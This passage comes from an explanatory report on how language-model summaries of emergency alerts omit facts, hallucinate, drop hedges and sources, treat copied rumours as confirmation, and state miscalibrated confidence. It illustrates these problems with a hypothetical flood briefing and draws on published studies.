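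In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) studied a task closer to writing a situation summary. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. Two small models, Gemma3 and Phi-4, left out many speakers from the middle of the debate entirely. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured early speakers, while GPT-5 showed the least bias. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly change the effect of speaking order.

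The models also represented speakers of less widely used languages less accurately, even when working from official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that those translations had already lost information, because the Parliament often translates through a third language. They had few speeches in the rarest languages, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Input order seems to have a modest effect on news summaries. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for neutral overviews of 40 sets of three articles about abortion, presenting each set in every possible order. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but the difference was significant on one of three measures and shows a tilt in emphasis more than a loss of particular facts. Still, alerts usually arrive in chronological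 order, so a tilt towards the start of the input would favour the oldest news.

#### Longer inputs and rarer facts

The length of the input matters, regardless of where a fact appears in it. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared 12 models' summaries of 100 American civil rights cases with summaries by legal experts. The cases ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At 40 tokens per alert, the longest would equal nearly 13,000 alerts.

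Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 12 models. On a checklist of 26 kinds of detail, 66.6% of the details it gave matched the expert's (precision), but it included only 55.3% of the expert's details (recall). Ten of the models had precision at least ten points above recall, so they mostly fell short by leaving details out. Gemini's combined checklist score was about 10% lower on the longest cases than on the shortest.

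The models did well on filing dates and judges' names but poorly on settlements. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0 and 0.12 out of 1 on the three settlement items. A settlement can be the most important fact in a case, but it tends to appear rarely and near the end of the documents, while the parties' names recur throughout. The care home's call is a close parallel. But settlements are also complicated, and only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so the study cannot separate the effect of rarity from those of position and difficulty.

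Part of the shortfall may be due to the models' summaries being too short. For the longer cases, the experts' summaries averaged about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models produced 500 to 800. *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026) found that an ordinary model's summaries became less relevant as meeting transcripts got longer, while those from a system that worked through the transcript in segments stayed about as relevant. But that system's summaries were also at least twice as long as the other models', relative to the transcript, so length may explain part of its advantage too.

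#### Reading in stages

Having the model read the material in pieces is an obvious remedy, but it has had mixed results. Dou and colleagues had models go through each case in chunks and update a checklist as they went. Recall was 28 points higher than in the summaries by the five best models, although a checklist has no word limit and was bound to hold more. Wrong entries also tended to stay on the list. In the parliamentary study, the models first filled in a form for each speech, recording its issue, position, arguments and proposals, then summarised each of those topics across the whole debate. This improved coverage of the middle speakers, but with GPT-5 and the Claude models, the summaries lost some accuracy on the first speakers.

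Condensing the source material in a first step does not always help. *Parthenon Law* (2026) tested an AI agent on legal tasks and found that its accuracy fell as the number of documents grew. Giving the agent a ready-made summary of each document did not help, because it treated the summaries as source material instead of using them to find the right page in the originals. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write medical notes from transcripts of 25 consultations. When the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote from the list, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25.

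The two successful versions gave the model a form with fields for the information readers needed, while the two failures used free summaries or a loose list of facts. Four studies in different fields are not enough to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, since an empty field prompts the model to look for something to fill it. A form can also do harm if its designer forgot to include a field for people who need rescue.

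### Instructions and length limits

Developers ask for some omissions. Ten thousand alerts of 25 words each total 250,000 words, so a 200-word briefing can hold less than a thousandth of that text. HDX Signals leaves out most figures because its developers instruct the model to do so in the prompts.

The length limit also affects which kinds of fact a summary keeps. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* measured which questions a reader could answer from summaries of different lengths. For medical trials, even ten-word summaries usually gave the topic and the condition under treatment. The study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. Someone reading a very short summary therefore tends to learn what a trial was about but not how far to trust it. HDX Signals headlines are also limited to ten words.

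Limits on input length can cause just as many facts to be lost. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that summarises patients' records at a San Diego hospital system. It could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output, and one physician complained that this left room for just two notes. Newer models accept far more; GPT-5.1's limit is 400,000 tokens. But the hospital ran its test in August and September 2024 with a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, because that was what the vendor supplied. An emergency office that buys a finished product could easily end up with an older, more limited model too.

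The hospital's tool also used the same prompt for everybody. Kahl and colleagues think this contributed to the omissions, since emergency physicians and family doctors look for different things in a record. The needs of a donor and an ambulance dispatcher differ even more, and a prompt that requests "the most important developments" does not specify which of them the summary is for.

Better instructions can greatly reduce omissions. Asgari and colleagues revised the prompt for one type of note over several rounds, adding rules to preserve quantities, list medicines with their doses and include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. Across the 25 notes, major omissions fell from 61 to none and minor ones from 130 to 54. The added detail did not bring more hallucinations, which went from four to three.

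This is encouraging, but the researchers were improving prompts for their own product and tested each version on the same 25 consultations. Some of the gain may not carry over to new patients. The rules also relied on doctors knowing in advance what a good note contains. A similar list for a flood summary might include every request for rescue, every closed road and every place that has not reported, but nobody can list everything that will matter in the next disaster.

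### How often clinical summaries omit and invent

Medicine provides the best evidence on how common these errors are, because clinicians can compare a summary with the full record line by line. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors check each of 450 notes from 18 versions of their system, with a senior clinician settling disagreements. They found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained hallucinations, and that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained relevant information that the notes omitted.

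One of those percentages is a share of what the model wrote and the other is a share of what people said, so they are not directly comparable, and counts are easier to interpret.

| | Total | Major | Share that were major | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 84 | 44% | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 286 | 16.7% | 0.64 |

An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The omission count may be somewhat high, since one missing topic can take up several sentences of conversation. Even so, a reviewer who looked only for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

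*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found that, of 100 summaries by GPT-4, 47 omitted something relevant and 42 contained a hallucination. The original notes were typically only about 800 words long, so long inputs cannot explain the omissions. Fifteen of the hallucinations occurred when the model filled gaps where identifying details had been removed. Notes in normal use would not have these gaps.

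One physician rated the potential harm of every error from 0 to 7. Omissions were slightly more harmful on average, at 0.67 compared with 0.42 for hallucinations. The most dangerous error was a hallucination, in which the model attributed a patient's symptoms to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. Two omissions could have led to permanent harm, one of which was the failure to mention that staff had activated the hospital's stroke procedure.

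In the San Diego test, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries, making 46 remarks about missing information and five about hallucinations. This is weaker evidence, because they were giving feedback and not checking every sentence. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) examined a more recent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using software to suggest omissions in its summaries of 25 hospital stays. Clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary. That average includes omissions that only one of the two clinicians accepted, but it may miss others because they reviewed only the software's ten highest-ranked suggestions for each summary. Such software is still unreliable, partly because an omission leaves no text to inspect, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out.

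Omissions probably outnumber hallucinations in crisis briefings. The clinical studies point that way despite their different methods, and the legal study also found that models mostly failed by leaving things out. The rates in these studies are a poor guide to the rates in crisis briefings, however. Most of the clinical figures come from 2023 versions of GPT-4, and a current model might do much better. But most of these studies gave the model the complete text, so they mainly measured facts lost in drafting. A crisis briefing can also lose facts when reports are collected, filtered and clustered, and its sources contradict each other more often than the entries in one patient's record do.

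Judgments of an omission's severity are even harder to transfer from medicine to crisis response, because severity depends on whether someone can recover the missing fact. A doctor with an incomplete summary can open the record or ask the patient, but a duty officer who has never heard of Rowan House has no reason to call it.

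## How false statements enter a briefing

The most dangerous sentence in the River Lenn briefing was "Alderton Bridge, which closed earlier because of floodwater, has reopened to all traffic." Message 9 reports the bridge as closed with a damaged pier, so anyone who finds that message can see the briefing is wrong.

Suppose the briefing had also given the bridge a weight limit of 40 tonnes. None of the twelve messages mentions a weight limit, so none supports or contradicts the figure. A checker would have to read every message to confirm that the figure has no source, and would still not know whether it is true.

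Researchers call a statement that misrepresents its source an intrinsic hallucination, and a statement that adds something from outside the source an extrinsic one.

Models seem to misrepresent the source more often than they add to it. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models summarise 1,278 news articles. GPT-3.5 split each summary into single facts and checked them against the article. The researchers then examined by hand 100 of the statements that failed this check, all from the more accurate models. Of these, 83 misrepresented the article and 17 added outside information. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of the 17 additions, and the others produced only six.

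The balance depends on the task. When the same researchers had models simplify texts, 49% of the errors they examined involved new information. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested clinical trial summaries for different audiences and found that unsupported claims were the main failure and were slightly worse in the versions for patients. An emergency office's plain-language version for the public will probably contain more additions than a briefing for its own staff.

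### The forms that matter in a crisis

The table shows seven errors that a model could make in the flood. The French post in the last row is an extra, invented alert.

| Error | In the alerts | In the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or unit | 340 homes without power | 340 people without power |
| Wrong place | Alder Bridge reopened | Alderton Bridge reopened |
| Merged events | Water on the road at Alder Bridge, pier damage at Alderton Bridge | One bridge closed by water and pier damage |
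| Outdated fact | Alder Bridge closed at 06:05 and reopened by 08:20 | Alder Bridge is closed |
| Lost negation | 9 residents cannot walk | 9 residents can walk |
| Invented cause | Alderton Bridge closed, damage to a pier | Floating debris hit Alderton Bridge |
| Mistranslation | *Le barrage est levé* (the roadblock has been lifted) | The dam has been raised |

Some of these errors look trivial but can have practical consequences. At two or three people per home, the power cut affects more than twice the number of people given in the briefing. The lost "not" would change which vehicles the duty officer sends to Rowan House. An invented cause can also mislead. Someone who thinks water closed Alderton Bridge will expect it to reopen when the river falls, but a damaged pier needs an engineer.

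Outdated facts are especially hard for software to catch because they do appear in the source. "Alder Bridge is closed" matches message 2 almost word for word, and only a comparison with message 11 shows that it is outdated. To make that comparison, the software has to tell the two bridges apart. It will merge them if it treats similar names as the same place, but if it requires an exact match, it may not connect a later post about "the old bridge at Alder" with Alder Bridge and so leave an outdated closure in the briefing. A list of local place names with coordinates would help more than adjusting the matching rule.

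Mistranslation often happens before drafting begins. *Barrage* can mean a dam or a roadblock in French, and "1.500" in a German report means one thousand five hundred. If a separate program translates the alerts first, the drafting model receives only the English text, and so does any later check that uses the same translation.

There is little evidence on how common each form is. Ravichander and colleagues found that wrong names and wrong predicates (what a sentence asserts about its subject) were common among the misreadings, while grammatical errors were rare. The review *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists changed quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order among the errors that models still make, and says they are hard to detect reliably. Neither source gives a separate rate for lost negations or mistranslations.

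### Where the false statements come from

#### Filling a gap

Flood reports usually give a time, a cause and the number of people affected. A model learns this pattern in training, so when the alerts lack one of these details, it is likely to fill in a plausible one. Williams and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this with hospital notes that had blanks in place of identifying details.

When a model adds a detail, it may be making it up rather than recalling a real fact from its training. Ravichander and colleagues could check this for OLMo because its training data is public. Of the 50 OLMo errors they examined, 23 were additions, and about seven of those gave a date or other information about time. For each added fact they could look up, they sampled ten relevant training documents and found no support for it. Ten documents is a small sample, but the result suggests that OLMo was making up details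 that sounded right.

In other cases, what the model learned in training conflicts with the source. *NTS-CoT* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) names such conflicts as one cause of false statements in news summaries. A crisis makes these conflicts more likely because it changes things that had been stable for years. For example, a model may have learned from hundreds of documents that a hospital takes emergency patients, while a single alert reports that it stopped this morning.

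#### Fusing passages

The sentence about Alderton Bridge is false, although every phrase in it came from the messages. The bridge's name came from message 9, the floodwater from message 2 and the reopening from message 11.

The similar names make the mistake more likely. Five of the twelve messages contain "Alderton", as the name of a gauge, a school, a bridge or a district, while only two contain "Alder Bridge". Once the model has written "Alder", both "Bridge" and "ton" are plausible continuations. If it writes "Alderton Bridge", it still has to describe what happened to a bridge, and the latest bridge news in the messages is "reopened to all traffic".

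An omission at an earlier stage can also cause the model to fuse two places into one. Suppose the software deletes message 2 as a near-copy of message 9. The model then receives one report of a closure, at Alderton Bridge, and one of a reopening, at Alder Bridge. It could reasonably conclude that both names refer to the same bridge, because it has no report of Alder Bridge closing. A careful human reader might make the same mistake. A better drafting model would not reliably prevent it, but keeping message 2 probably would.

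#### Passing errors up from earlier summaries

If a section summary contains the false sentence about Alderton Bridge, the model that writes the opening paragraph will treat it as source material. Checking the opening paragraph against the section summary would miss the error, because the summary contains it too. The same thing happens when software produces the 09:00 briefing by revising the 08:35 text.

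Lyu and colleagues studied a pipeline of this kind that produces timelines, which are dated lists of the main events in a news story. A model summarises each article, the software groups summaries of the same event, and the model condenses each group into one dated entry. Before designing their own version, the researchers had volunteers check summaries of 1,500 articles and found that 28.6% contained something unfaithful to the article. Of 300 dated entries, 23.7% left out information. The paper does not name the model behind these counts, but its later experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so the percentages are out of date.

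They still show how quickly errors can build up. If an entry draws on five article summaries and 28.6% of summaries contain an error, the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − (1 − 0.286)⁵ ≈ 0.81

This assumes that the errors are independent. Many errors would be lost when the model condensed the five summaries into a sentence or two, and the correct summaries might outweigh a wrong one. But readers would see any remaining error without the article that could expose it.

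The pipeline dates each group of summaries by the date that appears most often in them. This makes sense for a news story that many outlets have covered, but it would be the wrong rule for road closures in a flood, because ten old reports that a road is closed should not outweigh one new report that it has reopened.

The pipeline also tells the model to look for causes that connect the summaries in a group. In one example, the model added "for medical treatment" to a sentence about a politician's arrival in the United States. Such additions are useful when the sources give the reason. On the Lenn, the same instruction would encourage the model to attribute the pier's damage to the flood, a likely cause but one that appears in none of the messages. Removing the causal step barely changed the automatic scores, so a crisis team could probably leave it out without losing much.

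#### Errors near the end of a long summary

Long summaries can also become less faithful to their sources as they go on. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models write long and short summaries of documents from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split each summary into five equal parts, and another model scored how well the source supported each fact, from 0 to 1. With Wikipedia texts of 8,000 tokens and summaries of up to 2,000 words, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.76 in the first fifth and 0.61 in the last. Scores for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also declined towards the end, but those for Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline.

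Human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered, so how people arrange summaries probably doesn't fully explain the decline. The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. As the summaries grew, most of the models gave more weight to their own text, while Mistral's weights stayed fairly even. This correlation in a handful of models does not prove the cause.

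The scoring may also exaggerate the decline. It compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time, so a correct sentence that combines two passages can get a low score, and closing sentences often combine material. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The result is still a good reason to check the last page of a long report as carefully as the first, especially since readers may be tired by the time they reach it.

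The problem was smaller when Llama 3.1 summarised a document in chunks and then merged the results. The score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75. But merging creates an intermediate text that can carry errors forward, so developers who use this method should keep the original alerts attached to each chunk.

### How often current models do this

According to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026), the first large study of the problem, in 2020, found hallucinated content in more than 30% of machine-written summaries. Ravichander and colleagues found that GPT-4 made errors in about 3% of its statements when summarising news. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first counts summaries and the second counts statements, and a summary with ten statements can have an error in any of them. The 3% is also only a rough estimate, because the automatic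 checker used to produce it disagreed with a human on 9 of 100 sampled statements.

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, publishes the best-known ranking of newer models by how often they hallucinate. For the version launched in late 2025, models summarised more than 7,700 texts of up to 32,000 tokens, from news stories to technical manuals. Vectara's own classifier scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were above 10%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%.

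The rate alone is not enough reason for an emergency office to pick the small model. Because the rate is per summary, a model that writes longer summaries has more chances to fail, and a very short summary can avoid errors by leaving things out. The classifier's verdicts are also uncertain. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, acknowledges that detection models and LLM judges still struggle to identify hallucinations.

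*The FACTS Leaderboard*, from Google, ranks models in a different order. On its test of answering from supplied material, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. The scores are for whole answers, so they do not measure how many statements were wrong. They suggest that models among the best available a year ago did not always stick to the supplied text.

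Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, a more recent test of a narrower task, used 204 questions about figures that a long document did not contain and measured how often models avoided inventing evidence. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%, so even a recent model from a leading company can still invent evidence.

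This result is encouraging evidence that models can leave gaps unfilled, at least when a question draws attention to the gap. It is weaker evidence on whether they would confuse two bridges, because the test includes no second figure that they could mistake for the first. The leading models of 2026 probably add unsupported claims to a small minority of ordinary summaries, and to more when the source is long or technical, since Vectara found higher rates for both. A stream of alerts is usually long, and messages from engineers and river gauges can be terse and technical.

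None of these tests used crisis alerts. The citation check on the humanitarian reports by Decostanzi and colleagues comes closest, but a correct claim can still have the wrong passage attached.

### From one statement to a whole briefing

A low error rate per statement can still produce many faulty briefings. Suppose that each statement has a 1% chance of being false and that the errors are independent. The chance that a 40-statement briefing contains at least one is

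1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

One briefing in three would contain a false statement, even though 99% of all statements were correct. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Error rate per statement | Chance of at least one error in 40 statements |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 3% | 70% |

To keep the chance below 5%, the model could make no more than about one error in every 780 statements.

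The 1% is an assumption, but it is fairly close to the published figures. If Vectara's summaries contained ten statements each, a rate of 10% per summary would be about 1% per statement. If they contained 20, it would be about 0.5%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that has confused two bridges may repeat the mistake in the section on roads, the section on evacuation and the opening paragraph. At an error rate of 1% per statement, a briefing of 40 statements contains 0.4 errors on average, whether or not the errors are grouped. Those errors would affect 40% of briefings if no briefing had more than one, but only 10% if they always came in groups of four. Grouped errors affect fewer briefings but are more dangerous when they occur, because a reader who doubts one false statement will find others that are consistent with it.

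The calculation also gives every statement equal weight. A wrong opening time for the rest centre is a nuisance, but an error about which bridge is safe could put an ambulance in the river. An agency with ten minutes to check a briefing should use them on the statements that people will act on first, such as routes, locations and requests for rescue.

### What retrieval, instructions and checking can prevent

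Retrieval gives the model current material about the question, so the model is less likely to fill gaps with invented details. Retrieval works best for facts that rarely appear in training data, such as the state of a minor bridge this morning. Ravichander and colleagues point out that it cannot help when nobody has reported the fact. If no alert gives the depth of water at Rowan House, searching the alerts more thoroughly will not find it, and the briefing should state that the depth is unknown.

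Retrieval does little to prevent models from misreading their sources. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* notes that models contradict relevant material even when it is provided. Retrieval can also introduce an error by returning an early message without the later one that updates it. Developers can reduce that risk by attaching a timestamp to every passage and retrieving all later messages about the same place.

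An instruction to use only the sources is easy to add and worth including. It targets gap-filling, but its effect is limited. Vectara's prompt tells the model not to infer anything or use its internal knowledge, and the rates above 10% occurred anyway. The instruction would not have prevented the sentence about Alderton Bridge either, because everything in that sentence came from the sources.

More specific instructions may work better. Lyu and colleagues had the model identify the event, the people or organisations involved, the place, the date and the result before summarising each article. Human evaluators compared 217 dated entries with those of an earlier system and preferred the new ones for faithfulness 68% of the time. That comparison tested the whole pipeline rather than this step alone, but when the researchers removed parts one at a time, removing this step lowered the automatic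 scores most.

Asgari and colleagues found the opposite with medical notes, where extracting facts first led to many more hallucinations. This may be because their model wrote only from the extracted list, while Lyu and colleagues also gave theirs the original article. A crisis pipeline should probably give the model both the original messages and the extracted details. For the flood, those details would include the full name of each bridge, its latest status and the time of the message.

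Checking a finished draft can catch misreadings and additions. The software splits the draft into separate claims, compares each with the sources, and rewrites or removes any the sources don't support. If a check caught 80% of errors and added none, an error rate of 1% per statement would fall to 0.2%, and the chance of an error in a 40-statement briefing would fall from 33% to about 8%.

That would be a large improvement, but 80% is only an example, and a checker may share the writer's weaknesses. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, warn that a model checking its own work can repeat its original mistake. Their system uses one model to extract the claims and two others, from different companies, to vote on them. The voting models check the claims against the source document, Wikipedia and the open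 web, since any single search service may be out of date or incomplete. The system then changes as little of the text as possible. Xie and Ni report that this improved factual consistency on a collection of news summaries with small, deliberate errors.

An emergency office would have to adapt the design. It checks at most ten claims per summary, which is enough for a short news item but would leave at least 30 statements in a 40-statement briefing unchecked. Outside sources can also introduce errors when events move quickly. At 08:25, five minutes after the police reopened Alder Bridge, most web pages would still list it as closed, and a majority vote could replace a correct statement with an outdated one. For road closures and water levels, the newest official alert should usually outweigh older pages, however many there are.

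All these methods compare the briefing with its sources, so none can detect an error in a source. If the post about Corran Dam is false, "Corran Dam has failed" is false too, even though message 3 fully supports it. Retrieval would find the post, and the sentence would comply with the instruction to use only the sources and pass a check against the stream. Writing "a social media post claims that Corran Dam has failed" would be accurate, but the duty officer still wouldn't know whether to evacuate the valley.

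## How uncertainty is lost, estimated and stated

The River Lenn briefing states that "Multiple reports indicate that Corran Dam has failed", which sounds much surer than the single rumour behind it.

### How doubt disappears

A hedge is a word or phrase that shows how sure a writer is, such as "possible" or "unconfirmed". Hedges are easy to lose in a summary because a sentence without its hedge is shorter and still describes the same event.

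Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured this loss in summaries of hospital records. They had three models summarise 1,200 documents for the next clinician. The documents contained 9,184 findings whose wording showed how certain the doctor was, and the summaries mentioned about half of them. Of those mentioned, 38% to 42% appeared as definite statements, so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". The models made a finding sound less certain in only about 2% of cases.

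When the researchers told the models to preserve hedges, the share of definite statements fell to between 24% and 29%. The share was higher in plain-language versions for patients, at 34% to 40% even with the instruction. An emergency office that rewrites its briefings for the public should therefore check the hedges again.

These rates are rough. About a third of the findings were firm denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the rates include more than lost doubt. Software also matched the wording and presumably counted any hedge it failed to recognise as lost. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the models dropped hedges. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned 78% of the phrases to the correct one of five levels of certainty.

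Summaries also lose attribution. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had models summarise 2,000 news articles and other models check the summaries for contested claims that had lost their source, as when "police said" disappears and the claim is stated as fact. On average the judging models found this in 44.9% of summaries, but they disagreed so widely (a standard deviation of 24.5 points) that the true share could be a fifth or two-thirds. The harm depends on the source: dropping "police said" from the reopening of Alder Bridge changes little, but dropping "a social media post claims" from the dam failure could cause a valley to be evacuated because of an unverified post.

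#### Conflicting figures

Suppose that at 09:00 the police report four people missing in Lower Alderton, and at 09:20 the county council reports seven missing across the valley. A briefing might give the total as seven, which assumes that the council's list includes the four, or as eleven, which assumes that the lists don't overlap. It might also say "between four and seven", which treats the figures as estimates of the same total, although they cover different areas.

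A rescue coordinator needs both figures, each with its source, time and area, until someone compares the names. The prompt for news summaries in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* instructs the model to give conflicting casualty figures with brief attribution instead of silently adopting the most frequent one. A crisis prompt should also require the time and area. Since models follow such instructions only some of the time, ordinary software could list every casualty figure from the alerts beside the briefing.

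### When one rumour looks like three witnesses

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the chance that Corran Dam had failed was put at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, before anyone posted about it. Suppose a post like this is five times more likely if the dam has failed than if it has not. The ratio is only five because people also post false alarms.

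If three people each saw the dam and posted independently, the calculation is

1/99 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/99

Odds of 125 to 99 are a probability of 125/224, or about 56%. But if one person posted and two others repeated it without knowing anything more, the copies add nothing. People repost a dramatic warning about as readily when it is false, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of about 1:

1/99 × 5 × 1 × 1 = 5/99

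That is 5/104, or about 5%. The phrase "multiple reports" can lead readers to make the first calculation, but the evidence supports only the second.

A 5% chance of a dam failure is still alarming and easily justifies a call to the operator. The river gauge could also help. If the dam is upstream of Alderton, its failure should have caused a sudden jump in the water level, but by 08:30 the river was rising more slowly. If that reading is ten times less likely after a failure, the odds fall from 5 to 99 to 0.5 to 99, or about 0.5%. One reading from a separate instrument is stronger evidence than any number of reposts, but a pipeline that puts the rumour and the gauge reading in separate clusters may never compare them.

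#### Reports that are partly independent

Some reposts do add information, since a neighbour who shares a warning may also have seen the hazard. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much such reports are worth. In its test, each report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.7 at an error correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6, and one if they were copies.

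The researchers then told several models which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were linked. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the evidence almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three pure copies of one report the weight of about 2.9 separate reports.

Telling a model to count each source once can make its estimates less accurate. When three reports had the same source label but independent errors, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the correct probability without this instruction, but with it their answers were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

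#### What models do with copies

Crisis pipelines rarely have information about how closely their reports are linked. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested four models in a situation closer to this. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, presented them as news reports, and asked the models whether the claims were true. The table shows how often each model accepted them.

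| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted claims on the basis of one report. The rise from 64% to 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be chance, but the model accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording. That is a concern in a crisis because people often reword a rumour before passing it on.

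The note made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims about invented people as well, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the three reports as one. The models had no way to determine which claims were true, so the experiment measures what leads them to accept a claim, not how accurate they are. All four models are also fairly old. The results for Opus 5.5 suggest that the best current models can handle copies well when told which reports are copies.

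Edited news contains many copies too. In a sample of 200,000 articles, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, and the true share is probably higher because many articles' near-copies were outside the sample. In a simulated news stream, showing a model only one report from each group of copies cut the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. But the software found copies by comparing wording, and it caught none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. Records of where each report came from would be a better way to identify copies.

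Recognising that reports share an origin may not stop a model from giving them too much weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several publications from the same clinical trial.

### What calibration means

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to many statements and about 80% of them turn out to be true, it is well calibrated at that level.

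Suppose an emergency office checks 100 statements from last winter's briefings:

| Stated confidence | Statements | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The model was well calibrated at 60% confidence but overconfident by 20 points at 90%. An officer who knew this could treat "90%" as about 70%, at least for similar events.

The Brier score combines the errors into a single number by squaring the difference between each statement's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, and averaging the results. A lower score is better. A true statement at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while a false one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. In the example, the 90% group averages 0.25 and the 60% group 0.24. The more confident group scored slightly worse even though more of its statements were true, because confident errors raise the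 score sharply.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a probability useful. If one flood rumour in ten is true, a model that gives every rumour a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help the duty officer decide which rumour to check first. The model also has to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones.

A confidence score can refer to what a source claims or to whether the claim is true. A model may assign 99% confidence to the reading that a post claims the dam has failed, with almost no evidence about whether it has. If a briefing prints "99% confidence" beside the sentence, readers could mistake the score for the probability that the dam has failed, with disastrous results.

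### Getting a confidence estimate from a model

The simplest way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. This works with any model and adds almost nothing to the cost. Developers can also use the probabilities that a model calculates for each word, but many commercial services do not provide them.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with Brier scores of 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Someone who picked one of the four options at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect 0.1875, and five of the models scored worse than that. The best models were about level with the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question.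 Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. The test questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, the exact wording of books and facts that the model could not know, so they provide little direct evidence about floods. But judging a rumour about a dam from a few short messages is hard, so overconfidence is the more likely error in a crisis.

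Stated confidence can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could identify an author's age. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident on average than others. On a task like that, a high confidence score depends more on which model an agency uses than on whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for answers that score well, can make calibration worse, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent.

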